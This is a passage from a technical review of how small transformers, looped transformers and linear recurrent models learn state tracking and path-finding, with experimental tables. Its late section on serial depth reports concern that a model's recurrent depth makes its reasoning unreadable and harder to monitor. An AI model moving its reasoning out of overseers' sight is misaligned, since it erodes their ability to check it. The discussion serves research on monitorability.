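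Liu and colleagues, by contrast, trained transformers to compute parity on 100 symbols. Their networks were given the correct state after every symbol as a training target, whereas those of Altabaa and colleagues were trained only on the final answer. This difference is probably an important reason for the better result, because the early states depend on very few bits and so are easy to learn first. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove this.

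Networks can fail to learn a function even when its sensitivity is low. Altabaa and colleagues' networks learned the parity of two or three fixed positions, but not when the input specified which positions. The theory also covers only functions of bits, with all inputs equally likely.

Abbe and colleagues (2024) propose a different measure, globality, which is roughly the number of input tokens that must be considered together. They conjecture that a transformer can learn to do better than guessing exactly when this number stays constant as inputs grow. By this rough description, parity is as hard as possible, since knowing 99 of 100 random bits still leaves an even chance of guessing the answer. But this depends on what other information the learner is assumed to have. If it includes the total number of 1s, parity is trivial.

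### Programs that can only count

Success on longer inputs requires a solution that works beyond the training lengths. C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang (2024) use to study transformers, describes one family of such solutions. In a C-RASP program, information moves between positions only by counting:

C(i) = number of positions j ≤ i where B(j) is true

Here B is a yes-or-no property of a position. The program can then do simple arithmetic on the counts and compare them. Majority takes two counts and a comparison. Checking whether brackets of one type match also requires only counts. Parity has no C-RASP program, because a fixed set of comparisons can divide the possible counts into only a limited number of ranges, but odd and even counts keep alternating however large the counts get.

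Huang and colleagues (2025) consider an idealized learner that always chooses the simplest transformer that fits all inputs up to some length. If a task has a suitable C-RASP program, the learner eventually chooses a transformer that also works on longer inputs. The guarantee does not cover parity, so researchers usually predict that transformers will fail to generalize on it. The RASP-L conjecture of Zhou and colleagues (2024) is a similar but informal claim that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short program in a similar language solves the task at every length. Parity is a standard hard case for this conjecture too.

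Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories with the results of training small transformers. In their tests of longer inputs, they trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. Four of the theories did as follows:

| Theory | Parity | Correct predictions, familiar sizes | Correct predictions, longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC0 | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Rounds of messages | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
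| C-RASP | hard | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | hard | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

The networks failed on most of the tasks, which favours theories that predict failure. Predicting failure on every task would have scored 11 of 19 and 10 of 16, better than TC0, but C-RASP still does clearly better. C-RASP's main weakness is that it cannot look things up by content, as ordinary attention can. It therefore classes even one-hop lookup as hard, yet some networks learned that task and generalized to inputs eight times as long as any in training.

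The choice of position codes also mattered, and no single choice worked for every task. None of the theories accounts for this fully.

### From proofs to trained networks

A proof that a solution exists does not explain what a trained network does, and neither does a correct prediction of failure. TC0 contains parity, but the networks failed to learn it. C-RASP correctly predicts that failure because no C-RASP program computes parity, but the low training accuracy points to a problem with optimization. Mozer and colleagues similarly note that the proofs about log-depth transformers show that solutions can be constructed, not that they can be learned.

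Multi-hop lookup can be hard to learn even though it needs little depth. Four layers are enough for three hops, since the first hop takes two layers and each further hop can take one. Altabaa and colleagues' four-layer networks learned one hop at every input size they tried, but they learned two hops only for inputs of size 8 and never learned three.

The limits on S5 also concern arbitrarily long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their 2022 result does not rule out transformers solving hard problems on short inputs. The pairing method tracks 100 moves of five cups with seven layers, so if a 12-layer network makes mistakes at that length, the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ cannot be the reason.

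Depth can still matter at practical sequence lengths. For their log-depth paper, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. They measured how far into a sequence the best network of each size stayed at least 95 percent accurate. Each doubling of that distance took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in their construction. Their fitted line gives about 23 symbols for six layers and about 310 for 24.

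Extra width helped much less. At six layers, each doubling added only about seven symbols. If that trend continued far beyond the widths tested, a six-layer network would need vectors of roughly 2^49 numbers to reach 310 symbols. The agreement on depth suggests that these networks use some parallel method. It does not show that they learned to combine moves in pairs, because many methods could produce a similar slope.

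## Training small transformers on automata

Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on depth cover a single group. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 semiautomata, and with enough layers, their best networks were over 99 percent accurate on every one. But the learned solutions often failed on sequences unlike those in training, while an older recurrent design made no errors on such sequences.

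### Nineteen tasks

The tasks included the light switch, the three cups, the car on a circular track, corridors with walls, nested brackets and S5. For each task, Liu and colleagues trained networks similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers. Every training sequence had 100 random symbols, and the network had to output the correct state after each one. Training used new sequences throughout, about 5 million at most. There are far too many possible sequences for a network to do well on the test by memorizing them.

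Liu and colleagues repeated the training 20 times for each task and depth. The table shows some of the shallower networks whose best run exceeded 99 percent accuracy.

| Task | States | Layers | Best run (%) | Median run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with nine squares | 9 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Light switch | 2 | 2 | 99.8 | 83.0 |
| Car on a circular track | 8 | 3 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Three cups (S3) | 6 | 5 | 100 | 81.3 |
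| Five objects, even rearrangements only | 60 | 7 | 100 | 77.2 |
| Four objects, even rearrangements only | 12 | 10 | 99.1 | 74.1 |
| Four objects, all rearrangements | 24 | 13 | 99.9 | 91.0 |
| Five objects, all rearrangements (S5) | 120 | 13 | 99.3 | 91.2 |

Harder groups generally needed more layers. The corridor needed only two, as many as the construction that finds the last wall uses. In a four-layer network trained on the corridor, some attention heads in the first layer spread their weight evenly, which is how a network would add up the steps. Some heads in the last layer focused on the latest contact with a wall. This fits the construction well, but Liu and colleagues could interpret only a few simple networks in this way.

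The order of difficulty does not follow the theory closely. Networks needed more layers for the even rearrangements of four objects, which form a solvable group, than for those of five objects, which form a non-solvable one. Limits on what the networks can express cannot explain this, because every even rearrangement of four objects is also one of five objects, with the fifth left in place. Liu and colleagues suggest that five objects may be easier to learn because each target identifies one of 60 states instead of one of 12, which gives the network more information. S5 took 13 layers, although the pairing method needs only seven for 100 steps. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), it is still an open question when training favours methods that exploit a group's structure over composing the steps one by one or in pairs.

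Accuracy here is the share of individual states predicted correctly, so 99 percent accuracy means an average of one wrong state per sequence. If the errors were independent, only about 37 percent of sequences would be entirely correct.

The best of 20 runs shows that training can find a solution, but not that it usually does. With four layers, the best light-switch network scored 100 percent and the median one scored 80.9 percent. More depth did not always help. On a task with three light switches at once, the best ten-layer network scored 100 percent, but the best 16-layer network scored 80.6 percent and the median 16-layer network scored 48.4 percent. Accuracy sometimes rose and then fell during training. Averaging the weights over recent training steps generally helped, while dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

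Rizvi and colleagues report that ordinary training also finds compact solutions for weighted automata, again on synthetic data.

### Counts that training rarely shows

Liu and colleagues suspected that the light-switch networks count flips. If so, the networks should fail on counts that were rare in training. To test this, the researchers trained networks on sequences of 40 symbols, each with an even chance of being a flip. Such sequences contain 20 flips on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The researchers then varied the probability of a flip from 5 to 95 percent.

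Accuracy fell sharply as the probability of a flip moved away from 50 percent. At 90 percent, a typical test sequence contains 36 flips, and only about one training sequence in 11 million contains that many. A one-layer LSTM (long short-term memory, a recurrent network introduced in 1997) stayed 100 percent accurate throughout. It kept a running summary of 128 numbers.

Sorting the test sequences by their number of flips showed the same pattern, except that the transformers did worse on low counts than on high ones, even though every training sequence passes through low counts on its way to 20. This is probably because low counts appear mostly at early positions in training. The fourth flip usually comes around position 8, but in a test sequence with very few flips, the count may still be four at position 40. Accuracy on low counts improved considerably when Liu and colleagues added a random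 offset to the position numbers during training, which suggests that the networks had learned to associate counts with positions.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives further reason to think that the difficulty is in telling odd from even. Its transformers learned counting and majority tasks almost perfectly and stayed accurate on inputs up to three times as long as in training. They did not do as well on variants of parity, and their accuracy on one variant was only 93.4 percent even at the training lengths.

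Liu and colleagues observed only outputs, so these results don't prove that the light-switch networks count flips. But there is no obvious reason for a network that updated a single on-or-off state to make errors that depend on the number of flips.

### Longer sequences

Liu and colleagues also trained networks on sequences of 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of up to 128, for the light switch and for nested brackets. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond length 40, while the LSTM's stayed perfect on both tasks.

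Unfamiliar positions were part of the cause. Adding a random offset of up to 400 to the position numbers during training, so that the network saw every position used in the test, helped a lot but did not bring accuracy to 100 percent. Leaving out position codes had a similar effect. For the light switch, unseen counts of flips are an obvious remaining cause. A random sequence of 80 symbols contains about 40 flips, but a training sequence of 40 symbols contains that many only if every symbol is a flip.

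Later experiments found the same weakness. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), an ordinary transformer tracking S5 on sequences eight times the training length got under 1 percent of final states right, which is about chance, while a recurrent variant got 97 percent right. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) found that making fixed-depth transformers larger did not produce gains comparable to those from recurrence.

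### Fewer labels

The networks described so far were trained with the full correct state as the target after every symbol. Liu and colleagues weakened this supervision in two ways. When the targets revealed only part of the state, such as the first entry of a rearrangement of five objects, the best of 25 transformers still reached at least 99.6 percent accuracy on every task, and the LSTM reached 100 percent.

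Then they revealed the full state, but only at randomly chosen positions. As the labels became sparser, the transformers' accuracy fell substantially on S5 but held up on the light switch. The LSTM's accuracy held up on both tasks.

A network that fails to learn S5 may still learn part of its structure. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) trained four-layer transformers to track S5 without written steps. Some learned only whether the overall rearrangement was even or odd. This narrows the 120 possible answers to 60, so the best achievable accuracy is 1.67 percent. These networks scored 1.5 to 2.0 percent, while the others scored about 0.8 percent, the rate for guessing among all 120. On parity, networks with dense supervision succeeded in 15 of 18 runs without written steps.

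### Writing out the states

Liu and colleagues repaired the failures by having the transformer write down each state. The sequence then alternates between inputs and states: flip, on, flip, off, and so on. To produce the next state, the transformer needs only the new input and the last state it wrote.

Written states alone brought no improvement on longer sequences, probably because the network could still compute each answer from all the inputs without using them. Liu and colleagues therefore added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby tokens. With both changes, the transformer was perfectly accurate when the share of flips changed and when the sequences became longer, just like the LSTM. A recency bias without written states should not help with parity, because every input matters equally however far back it is.

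The repair is slower than the parallel solution because the network must produce the states one at a time. It also makes the answer depend on what the network has written. In *Ceiling of a Task*, transformers trained to write out intermediate steps had perfect accuracy on parity at every length from 8 to 256, but their accuracy fell to about 50 percent when the researchers erased those steps.

### Errors in remembering one bit

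Transformers also make mistakes on a task that involves no counting, so unseen counts do not explain every failure. The five researchers who ran the 19-task experiments also tested whether transformers can remember a single bit, in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023).

Each sequence in the task consists of 256 instructions ("write", "read" or "ignore"), each followed by a 0 or a 1. After "read", the network must output the bit from the most recent "write". For example, after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the answer is 0. A two-layer transformer can do this without error, using attention to look up the most recent "write".

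In training, 80 percent of the instructions were "ignore", 10 percent "write" and 10 percent "read". Liu and colleagues tested the networks on two kinds of sequence that were possible but rare in training. In sparse sequences, 98 percent of the instructions were "ignore", which increased the average gap between writes from about 10 instructions to about 100. In dense sequences, only 10 percent were "ignore".

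They trained 10,625 transformers. Apart from a few runs in which training failed, the networks made no errors on 26,508 reads from sequences like those in training. On the rare sequences, most made occasional errors. The error rate varied between runs that differed only in their random starting point or the order of the data, and even from one moment to another in the same run. An LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs, with 133,000 weights to the standard transformer's 19 million and a twentieth as much training.

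One possible cause is that attention never puts all its weight on one position. If the correct position scores γ higher than each of the others, then among n positions its weight is

e^γ / (e^γ + n − 1)

With γ = 5, that is about 60 percent for 100 positions but only 13 percent for 1,000. So a lookup that works in a short sequence may fail in a long one. This cannot fully explain the errors, since the networks also made them on dense sequences, where the latest "write" is usually close by.

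Sharper attention also reduces errors without eliminating them. When Liu and colleagues added a training penalty for diffuse attention, errors fell by a factor of about ten, but some of the networks still put nearly all their attention weight on the wrong "write". In another experiment, a one-layer network trained on sequences of 500 symbols processed a sequence of 834 symbols with only two writes. It attended to the correct "write" at first, but by the end it attended only to recent symbols that carried no information.

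Adding sparse and dense sequences to the training data worked best by a wide margin, but even then only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors. More training on the original mixture helped less, and changing the network's size had no consistent effect.

Occasional lookup errors matter more when a solution uses many lookups. In the constructions for solvable semiautomata, for example, a wrong lookup at one stage can give every later stage a wrong input.

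### How much data state tracking needs

The failures on longer or rare sequences might not matter in practice if training could cover every case. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how much data this would take. The main task was addition modulo m, where a running total starts again from 0 when it reaches m. The total has m possible values, and with m = 2 the task is the light switch.

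They compared a six-layer transformer with a one-layer LSTM and searched for the smallest training set that let each learn the task. A training set counted as sufficient if at least one of 15 runs succeeded, so a typical run may well need more. The search took over 200,000 runs, with training sets of up to 16 million sequences.

The following table gives the results for the light switch. Training and test sequences had the same range of lengths, from 2 up to a maximum.

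| Sequences needed for lengths up to | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final answer only | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| Transformer, state after every symbol | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| Transformer, all states written out after the input | 36 | 198 | 744 | 1,000 |
| LSTM, final answer only | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| LSTM, state after every symbol | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

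Two sequences can be enough for the LSTM because the light switch's rule has only four cases (two states with two inputs each), and two long sequences usually contain them all. Longer sequences give the LSTM more examples of the same rule, whereas the transformer needs more data as the maximum length increases.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer learned parity from final answers at lengths up to 10, while Altabaa and colleagues' networks failed on eight bits. The standards for success differed, since Ebrahimi and colleagues needed only one successful run out of 15 across three learning rates.

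The number of states had an even larger effect. These are the results for lengths up to 20, with the state given after every symbol:

| States | Sequences needed by the transformer | Sequences needed by the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 3 | 66,800 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 million | 80 |
| 10 | not learned | 247 |

For five states, the transformer needed 2 million sequences, but only 1,700 when it wrote out all the states after reading the input. This format was much worse for the LSTM, which needed 37,100 sequences for the light switch at lengths up to 30, probably because it had to recover the whole input from its running summary before it could write the states.

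### Little sharing between lengths

Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that transformers need so much data because they learn a separate solution for each length. To measure this, they define a sharing factor:

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

N₂ is the number of sequences needed to learn length 2 alone, N₃ the number for length 3, and so on up to the maximum length L. N_joint is the number needed to learn all these lengths with one network. If the network uses one method for every length, examples of one length help it learn the others, and κ is greater than 1.

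For the LSTM, κ was well above 1, except when it had to write out the states after the input. For transformers, κ was around 1 or lower in every format. The lowest value, 0.28, was for addition modulo 5 at lengths up to 10 with the states written out. One transformer for all nine lengths therefore needed about 3.6 times as much data as nine separate transformers combined. The pattern was similar for S5 and for transformers modelled on the newer Llama 3 and Pythia designs.

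Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret values below 1 as interference between solutions for different lengths. With written states, there may be a simpler reason. If all inputs have the same length, each written state comes a fixed distance after the input symbol it depends on. With mixed lengths, that distance varies, so the network also has to learn to locate the symbol, which may account for some of the extra data it needs.

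A different experiment, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. They filled the training set with the shortest sequences first and gave the state after every symbol. The transformer needed 856 sequences to learn the light switch up to length 10. Only 1,020 sequences have two to nine symbols, and the researchers set some aside for testing, so the transformer needed nearly all the shorter sequences available, and perhaps some of length 10. The LSTM needed seven sequences, none longer than three symbols.

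On sequences twice the maximum training length, the transformers performed at or near chance in every format, including with written states. This agrees with Liu and colleagues, who found that written states do not help with longer sequences unless attention also favours nearby tokens.

### From artificial tasks to language models

With artificial tasks, researchers know exactly which sequences are rare in training, and they can train thousands of networks to find errors that a single test would miss. Neither is practical with a large language model. Liu and colleagues tried an English version of their memory task on several models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In the prompts, Alice turned a light on or off, Bob ate a banana or an apple, and the model had to complete "The light is turned". Larger models tended to do better, but all of them got worse as the sequences became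 longer. These models are several years old, and they may also have failed for other reasons, such as misunderstanding the task.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the same attention errors sometimes cause language models to contradict the text they were given. They did not test this and consider it difficult to test, because it is hard to identify which part of a large model performs a given lookup. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that growing data needs may help explain why language models do worse on very long inputs, but they too studied only small networks on synthetic tasks.

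Results can change with size even among small networks. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal reported that transformers without position codes never got a whole parity sequence right. Liu and colleagues got some right with the same setup, and think this may be because their networks had eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers, compared with at most four layers and 32 numbers in the earlier study. Large language models are bigger still and learn from far more varied data than any network in these experiments. Since more varied data was the best remedy for the memory errors, the failure rates of the small networks are a poor guide to those of large models.

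## Recurrent and looped networks as a test of the depth limit

If transformers learn shortcuts because they have too few layers, giving models more sequential steps should lead them to learn step-by-step solutions that also work on longer inputs. Researchers have tried this with looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, and with linear recurrent models, which keep a running summary, as an LSTM does, but use an update simple enough to train in parallel. The extra steps often help, but many of the remaining failures have other causes.

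### How looping works

An ordinary 12-layer transformer has 12 sets of weights and uses each once. A looped transformer has a smaller block of layers and sends its output back through the same block. One common version also adds the original input again before every pass:

H_k = F(H_{k−1} + E), for k = 1, …, K

E stands for the input token vectors, H_k for the vectors after k passes (with H_0 = 0), F for the block and K for the total number of passes. A three-layer block that runs ten times has a depth of 30 but the weights of only three layers.

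If the designer fixes K, the network is a deep transformer whose layers share weights, and the usual limits on fixed depth apply. The designer can also let K grow with the input, or sample it at random during training so that the user can choose it later.

As Mozer and colleagues point out, looping does not change the upward flow of information, so longer inputs still need more loops. A network that feeds its deepest result into the processing of the next symbol avoids this problem, but it can't process all the symbols at once during training.

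### Ten swaps in training, forty in the test

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* tested looping on a version of S5. Five people start with balls of different colours, pairs of them swap balls, and the network has to give the colour each person ends up with. Training examples had 2 to 10 swaps, with no feedback on the intermediate states. The looped networks ran one loop per swap.

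For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary transformers. One had seven layers and used about as much computation on the training lengths as the smallest looped network. Both networks were perfect on new examples of 2 to 10 swaps. The table gives the percentage of longer examples with all five colours right, averaged over three runs.

| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7 layers, width 128 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
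| Ordinary, 12 layers, width 256 | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| Looped, 1-layer block, width 128 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Looped, 4-layer block, width 256 | 99.4 | 35.1 |

The looped networks do much better, but they also get far more depth on the long examples. With 30 swaps, the four-layer block runs 30 times, for a total depth of 120 layers.

However, a lack of depth cannot fully explain why the 12-layer network failed. The pairing method needs six layers to combine 40 swaps, which leaves six to apply the result to the starting colours. Depth also does not explain the looped networks' results on 40 to 80 swaps, where they still ran one loop per swap but none averaged more than 0.2 percent.

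Changing the form of the input had as large an effect as looping. The one-layer block got 90.6 percent when each swap was a single token and there were no position codes. Adding standard position codes cut this to 18.0 percent. When each swap was a short sentence of several tokens, the network with position codes learned the training lengths perfectly but got only 0.3 percent on 11 to 19 swaps. The network without position codes did not learn even the training lengths. All four networks had the same number of layers and loops.

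Position codes probably hurt accuracy because longer examples contain positions absent from training. Codes that repeat every two swaps avoid this. With a six-layer block, they raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 19.3 to 27.3 percent, although the ranges of the individual runs overlap. Codes that repeat every five swaps reduced it to 2.9 percent, and the researchers do not know why.

Making the block deeper helped more than making it wider. On 20 to 40 swaps, a four-layer block of width 128 scored 23.1 percent, while a one-layer block of width 512 scored 15.1 percent despite having more than four times as many weights.

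The networks do not seem to carry out exactly one swap per loop. In a single run with a two-layer block, using 25 percent more loops than swaps raised accuracy on problems with 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0 to 29.4 percent. If each loop carried out one swap, the extra loops would have had no swaps left to carry out. With three times as many loops as swaps, accuracy was 24.4 percent.

### What the loops compute

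Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked inside looped networks to find out what they reuse on longer inputs. In the main task, the input is a starting entity followed by a list of relations, and the network must find the entity they lead to. Each relation rearranges the entities, so this is also state tracking with reversible inputs. Training used up to 11 relations and gave feedback only on the final answer.

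The comparison covers two designs, both with a three-layer block and no position codes. In the first, the number of loops matches the input length, and the network receives the input again before each loop. In the second, the network receives the input only once, and the number of loops is drawn at random during training. The designs also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loop schedule.

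The first design learned something very close to the step-by-step method. The marker at the end of the input holds the current entity, and in each loop it attends to the next relation and applies it. Liang and colleagues passed the marker's activations through the network's output layer and got the correct intermediate entity every time, even on inputs longer than those in training. When they replaced the marker's activations with those from another example, the network usually applied the next relation from the original input to the other example's entity, which is good evidence that it uses the stored entity.

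This network keeps its place in the list by marking the relations it has already used. Replacing a waiting relation's activations with their later, "used" version made the network skip that relation. For the 14th relation, accuracy on that step fell to 9.4 percent. Liang and colleagues then added back the average difference between waiting and used relations, measured on relations 5 to 11. Accuracy returned to its normal 93.8 percent, while a random change of the same size had no effect. The marking system therefore carries over to positions beyond the training range.

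The second design stores each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that leads to it, and the results advance by one or two positions per loop. The network can use these results only briefly. After further loops, one entity was still readable in 96.9 percent of cases, but the network's score for the correct next entity had dropped from 0.650 to 0.038. A probe would have found the entity even after the network could no longer use it.

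### Why they still fail

Both mechanisms deteriorate on much longer inputs. In the first design, with an input of 30 tokens, only 5.5 percent of the steps for relations 12 to 19 were correct. Liang and colleagues then took the end marker's activations from a run on the first 20 tokens of the same example and inserted them into the 30-token run at the same loop. Accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6 percent. The network had done the same number of steps in both runs, so the longer input must have damaged the stored entity, possibly because attention spreads over more positions, as in the memory task with "write" and "ignore".

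The marks on waiting relations also weaken, with an average strength that stays near 28 up to relation 15, then falls to 16.1 at relation 21 and 9.1 at relation 23. In the second design, on inputs with 29 relations, the peak probability of the correct intermediate entity falls from 0.982 for the fifth such entity to 0.713 for the sixteenth.

The networks rarely recover from an error. If each step has a chance h of going wrong, the chance of getting through K steps is

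(1 − h)^K

With an error rate of 2 percent per step, about 82 percent of ten-step chains finish without an error, but only 30 percent of 60-step chains do. The real decline is steeper because the error rate rises along the chain. Extra loops therefore allow more steps but also add more chances for error.

More loops also do not guarantee a step-by-step solution. Liang and colleagues trained the same designs on a task in which each step multiplies the running number by an input, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by m. When m is 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results, which means that many different sequences of earlier steps lead to the same number and the network can ignore how they differed. The first design gave correct answers on longer inputs for m = 50, although the early intermediate numbers were barely readable from its activations. The network did not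 need all of these numbers, though they might have been present in a form that the output layer cannot read.

When m is prime, the task preserves these differences, and the first design succeeded on longer inputs for only one of the three primes, compared with all five composite values of m. The networks had the extra depth in every case, but they generalized most reliably when they could discard information.

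### Linear recurrent models

In a linear recurrent model, the update is only a multiplication and an addition:

h_t = A(u_t) h_{t−1} + b(u_t)

Here A(u_t) is a matrix that depends on the new symbol. Two consecutive updates combine into one update of the same form, so training can use an associative scan. Mamba and DeltaNet are well-known models of this type.

Recurrence of this kind does not guarantee state tracking. Suppose the running summary of a light switch is a single number, and "flip" multiplies it by a and adds b. If a is between 0 and 1, a long series of flips makes the number settle or drift in one direction, so it cannot keep alternating. If a is −1 and b is 0, the number changes sign at every flip.

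Grazzi and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors in certain directions, and a negative eigenvalue also reverses them. With finite precision, a linear recurrent model whose matrices have only positive eigenvalues cannot track parity. Allowing negative eigenvalues in Mamba and DeltaNet enabled both models to learn parity and improved their performance on other state-tracking tasks.

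DeltaNet makes it easy to see what changes. Its matrices have the form

A = I − β k kᵀ

where I is the matrix that changes nothing, k is a vector of length 1 and β is normally between 0 and 1. The eigenvalue in the direction of k is 1 − β. For three cups, take k = (1, −1, 0)/√2. With β = 1, the matrix replaces the first two entries of the summary by their average, and so loses track of which was which. With β = 2, the eigenvalue is −1 and the matrix swaps the two entries exactly.

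Rearranging five objects can take up to four swaps, so an input symbol that represents such a rearrangement needs a product of up to four of these matrices. Grazzi and colleagues proved that such products are enough for any finite semiautomaton. This does not conflict with the conjectured limit on S5, because the recurrence within a single layer takes T steps, or about log T rounds with a scan.

Extending the range of β adds no layers or time steps. The original models already had a recurrence as long as the input, but it could not express a swap.

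### What sharing weights adds

Depth is a real limit when an input is too long even for the parallel methods. In the ball-swapping experiment, 12 layers were enough in principle, but the ordinary network lacked a rule that carried over to longer inputs.

Sharing weights makes such a rule easier to learn. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights and learns only what is useful at that stage for the training lengths. In a looped network, every loop trains the same block, so loop 15 can run on weights already trained in the first ten. This agrees with the data needs that Ebrahimi and colleagues measured, where the LSTM learned one rule for all lengths and the transformers shared little between lengths.

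The looping experiments cannot fully separate the effects of weight sharing and depth, because sharing allows a network to gain depth after training, whereas layers added to an ordinary network would have untrained weights. A looped network limited to seven loops in both training and testing would be a fairer comparison with the seven-layer transformer. The collapse on 40 to 80 swaps still shows that depth and shared weights together are not enough. The network must also preserve its state through many updates and find the right input for each one.

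### How deep deployed models are

Counting layers is a poor way to compare models when some of them use loops or linear recurrence. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count operations instead. Their measure, developed at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, builds on an idea from Google DeepMind. It is roughly the length of the longest chain of operations that does not pass through text of the kind the model learned in pretraining, where each operation may combine only two 32-bit numbers.

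For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and an input of S tokens, the depth is approximately

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. They appear because adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds. Input length matters little. With d = 16,384, going from about a thousand tokens to a million raises the depth per layer from 83 to 93. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers, a more careful count gives at most 1,954.

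Written reasoning of any length does not increase this number, because each token counts as a break in the chain. A loop multiplies the depth of the looped block by the number of passes. Nanbeige4.2-3B is one openly documented example. Raschka explains that it runs the same 22 layers twice, which gives it an effective depth of 44 layers.

Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open-weight models has grown slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights active for each token. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year and companies keep dividing it between model size and data in the usual way, depth will grow by about 22 percent a year, doubling every three to four years. No open-weight model that writes out its reasoning exceeds 17,000.

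The measure sometimes overstates the depth that matters. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two small normalization routines in each of 61 layers contribute 12,200 operations in total, although each routine handles only 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in the measure. Kimi-K3 also scores high for its size because it uses a linear recurrent layer related to DeltaNet, but they consider this a real, if smaller, increase in what the model can do without writing.

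The evidence for closed models is mostly indirect. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, used in part of the model. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique's use to keep the model's reasoning legible.

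OpenAI's documents do not settle the matter. The *Safety overview* (2026) does not mention recurrent depth, and the section on data and training in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no number of layers or loops. In the most specific company statement, which Sheffield and colleagues quote, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki puts the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

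That statement gives only a ratio, since outsiders do not know GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and if depth grew 22 percent a year, it would have doubled by September 2026 without any loops. A doubling could therefore reflect either modest looping or ordinary growth.

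OpenAI could also change the number of loops later. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* raises the possibility that OpenAI trained the model with many loops and currently runs it with few. In the ball-swapping networks, running more loops than in training helped only up to a point, but those networks were tiny and were trained with one loop per swap.

Some safety researchers told Kahn that Astra could set a precedent for models whose reasoning nobody can read. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributes this to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture, Gizmodo reports.

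## Path-finding in small transformers

In state tracking, the input determines every step, but in path-finding the network must choose between possible steps, and the right first step may depend on a connection many steps away. Path-finding is therefore a common test of latent planning, in which a network works out a route within a forward pass before it outputs the first step. Small transformers can learn to do this, but success has depended much more on the training data than on the number of layers.

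### A star with one right branch

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a very simple version of the problem. The graph is a star, with several arms of equal length leading out from a start node, and the goal is at the end of one arm. For example, node 10 might be the start of three arms:

- 10 → 3 → 8 → 1
- 10 → 6 → 2 → 9
- 10 → 5 → 4 → 7

The network receives the nine connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal. If the goal is 9, it must output 10, 6, 2, 9. The only choice is the first node after 10. A solver working forwards has to check each arm, but it can avoid this by working backwards from the goal, since only 2 leads to 9, only 6 leads to 2, and only 10 leads to 6.

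In standard training, a language model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. When it learns to predict the 2 in this example, the 6 is already in its input, so it only has to find the connection that begins with 6 and copy the other end. The same method works for every later node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once a network has learned to copy, only predicting the first node still trains it to trace an arm.

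They trained networks on 200,000 such examples and tested each on new stars of the same size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 Large, a language model with 36 layers.

| Arms | Steps to the goal | Guessing an arm | Standard training | First node only | Path reversed | Earlier nodes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 19 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
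| 5 | 4 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

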